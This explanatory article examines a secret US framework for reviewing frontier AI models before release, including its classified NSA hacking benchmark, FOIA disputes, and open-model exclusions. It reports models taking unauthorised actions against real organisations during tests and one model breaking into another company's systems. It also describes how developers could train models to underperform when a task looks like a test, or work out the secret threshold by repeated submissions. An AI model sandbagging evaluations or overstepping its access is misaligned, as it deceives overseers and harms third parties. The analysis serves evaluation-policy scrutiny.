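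Several groups have tried to get the document. On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four parts of the government under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request official records. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group said it also wanted to know which companies were involved and what legal authority the framework had. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that Democrats in Congress were still asking for answers in October.

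On 30 October the government refused to release any records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that officials had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages. One was a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says the government refused despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

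The government cited three exemptions for the framework itself, covering classified information, records that another law keeps secret, and internal deliberations. The first is surprising because the White House official quoted by Axios in August had implied that the framework was unclassified. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, had argued that final agency decisions are "textbook public records", but that addresses only the exemption for internal deliberations. No public version seems to have appeared by early December, when Congress was considering bills that would put the review of frontier models into law.

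The White House added another voluntary arrangement in late September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a commitment on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### Why leave out open models?

According to Axios' sources, the framework explicitly says that it does not restrict open models (those anyone can download) after their release. The Yicai article reports that Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had opposed early limits on such models, arguing that they increase competition and help defenders improve computer security. The exclusion is also practical, because some of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which would be unlikely to hand an unreleased model to the NSA.

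But a review before release is most useful for an open model, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. A company that sells access to a closed model can add safeguards later or switch the model off. If the aim is to give banks and hospitals time to repair their systems before attackers get a new model, however, it makes little difference whether the attackers download it or pay for access to it.

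The exclusion also lets a developer avoid the review by publishing its model's parameters, whatever the model's score, which is easier than cheating on the test. Few companies would give away their best product to avoid a 30-day review, but one that already planned to give its model away would avoid the review without changing its plans.

Some makers of open models are also unhappy about the exclusion. Nolan reports that they worry customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. That would give developers a reason to want a high score, since a covered model would look both powerful and officially tested. The exclusion may not be final. On 5 August, the day after the White House meeting, The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering including open models.

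### What secrecy can prevent

The government is keeping the test questions, the threshold and the framework's rules secret. The case for secrecy is strongest for the questions. Singh and colleagues improved a small model's results by training it on Arena data, and a developer that had the NSA's questions could train its model to pass or fail them. Public tests also become less reliable over time, even without cheating. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the technology company noze, reports that OpenAI's model scored 100% on a public hacking benchmark but 39% on a version rebuilt with security flaws from the previous three months. The recent flaws may have been harder, but some of the gap probably comes from the model's knowledge of old flaws that people had already written about.

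Secret questions give less protection against a developer that wants a low score. The developer can train a model to do badly at hacking in general, or whenever a task looks like a test, without knowing the exact questions. The government would have to compare the score with other evidence, such as how the model performs for the developer's own security staff.

To keep the questions secret, the government also has to run the test on computers the developer can't monitor. On Chatbot Arena, developers that ran their own models saw every question sent to those models. The reports of high-security storage and access logs suggest the administration has thought about leaks of the model, but they don't cover who can see the questions.

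Hiding the threshold keeps developers from deliberately stopping just short of it. Nvidia could design its H20 chip to fall just below an export limit because the limit was public. A developer that doesn't know the threshold would have to give up more performance to be sure of staying under it.

But a developer that asks often enough can work out roughly where the threshold is. Suppose it has its own hacking test, scored from 0 to 100, whose results closely follow those of the classified benchmark. It submits a model that scores 50, and the government replies that the model isn't covered, so the threshold must be higher. A model that scores 75 is covered, which puts the threshold between 50 and 75. Each well-chosen model halves the range, and after four answers the developer knows the threshold to within about six points. It doesn't have to release the four models, because the order lets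 developers ask about models still under development.

Real developers would learn more slowly, because their own tests wouldn't match the NSA's exactly. The NSA could also move the threshold or change the test. But the order allows officials to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", and a score would reveal more than a yes-or-no answer. The government could slow this learning by withholding scores and limiting how many versions each company may submit.

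A small company with one model gets at most one answer, and may not know whom to ask. When Nolan wrote in August, even companies working with open models were unsure whether they could submit one. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favours large developers because they have read the rules and most others haven't. A small company that guesses wrong breaks no law, but it may struggle to promise customers a launch date if it can't tell whether the government will ask for a delay.

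The government has much less reason to hide the framework's rules than the test questions. Knowing how to apply, how long a review takes or how to contest a mistake wouldn't help a developer change its model's score. One critic quoted by The Daily Signal accepted that classifying the benchmark may be justified but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". The government could also publish old test questions once software makers have fixed the flaws involved. Outsiders could then judge whether the test was good, though they would still have to trust officials about the current version.

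### How test conditions change a cyber result

Hacking tests need this kind of outside scrutiny because their results depend so much on how testers set them up. Nolan describes July tests in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave models internet access and turned off important safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute said these came from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents, so the total also depends on what counts as one action.

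Switching off the safeguards makes sense for measuring what a model can do, but the result doesn't show what customers can get it to do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) and Sol solved 34 (15%). With safeguards on, a stronger model can therefore look safer than a weaker one. If each model had refused challenges at the rates OpenAI gives and solved the rest at the rates Irregular gives, Astra would have solved about 3% of the total and Sol about 6%. A 5% threshold would then have covered Sol and missed Astra, though these figures are only an illustration because the two sets of tests used different tasks.

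Testers can also change the test conditions by accident. Irregular misconfigured a test of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and gave the model internet access, according to a report in The Information that Nolan summarises. The model then broke into another company's systems. A model that gets online during a test might also find help there, which would make its score overstate what it can do alone.

The scoring rule can matter as much as the setup. One AISI test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which the institute thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. AISI reported that the model finished in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Those attempts score 30% if only a complete takeover counts, but 69% if each step earns credit. A 50% threshold would therefore cover the model only if the score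 included partial credit.

Readers can make these allowances because the conditions of these tests became public. If the NSA misconfigured a classified test, a developer's model might be covered by mistake. Competitors, customers and researchers could not discover the error, and even the developer might never see enough of the test to complain.

### A separate assessor

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a way to check the test without making it public. Liu reads the order as letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide whether each model meets it, which she argues leaves no qualified outsider to catch errors. She would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models. Federal officials would still make the final decision.

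These centres already do classified work for the agencies involved and have secure buildings and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. This would avoid the conflict of interest at QS, which ranked universities that bought its services. Liu admits that another step would take time and resources but thinks this is manageable because the centres are already under contract.

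The proposal would do less to make the assessors independent of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds several of the centres. The NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it has its own uses for models that are good at hacking, and a lower threshold would give it early access to more models. A research centre might hesitate to tell its main customer that the threshold was too low. Representative Lori Trahan, who wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI, objected to leaving the subject "buried inside the national security apparatus", according to Nolan.

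Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners, because early access is valuable and the order doesn't specify who qualifies. If a bank gets a strong model a month before its competitors, it can repair its systems first. The government could publish the criteria without revealing anything about the test. An assessor with access to the classified test could also find a mistake in its setup, but the public would learn of it only if the government disclosed it.
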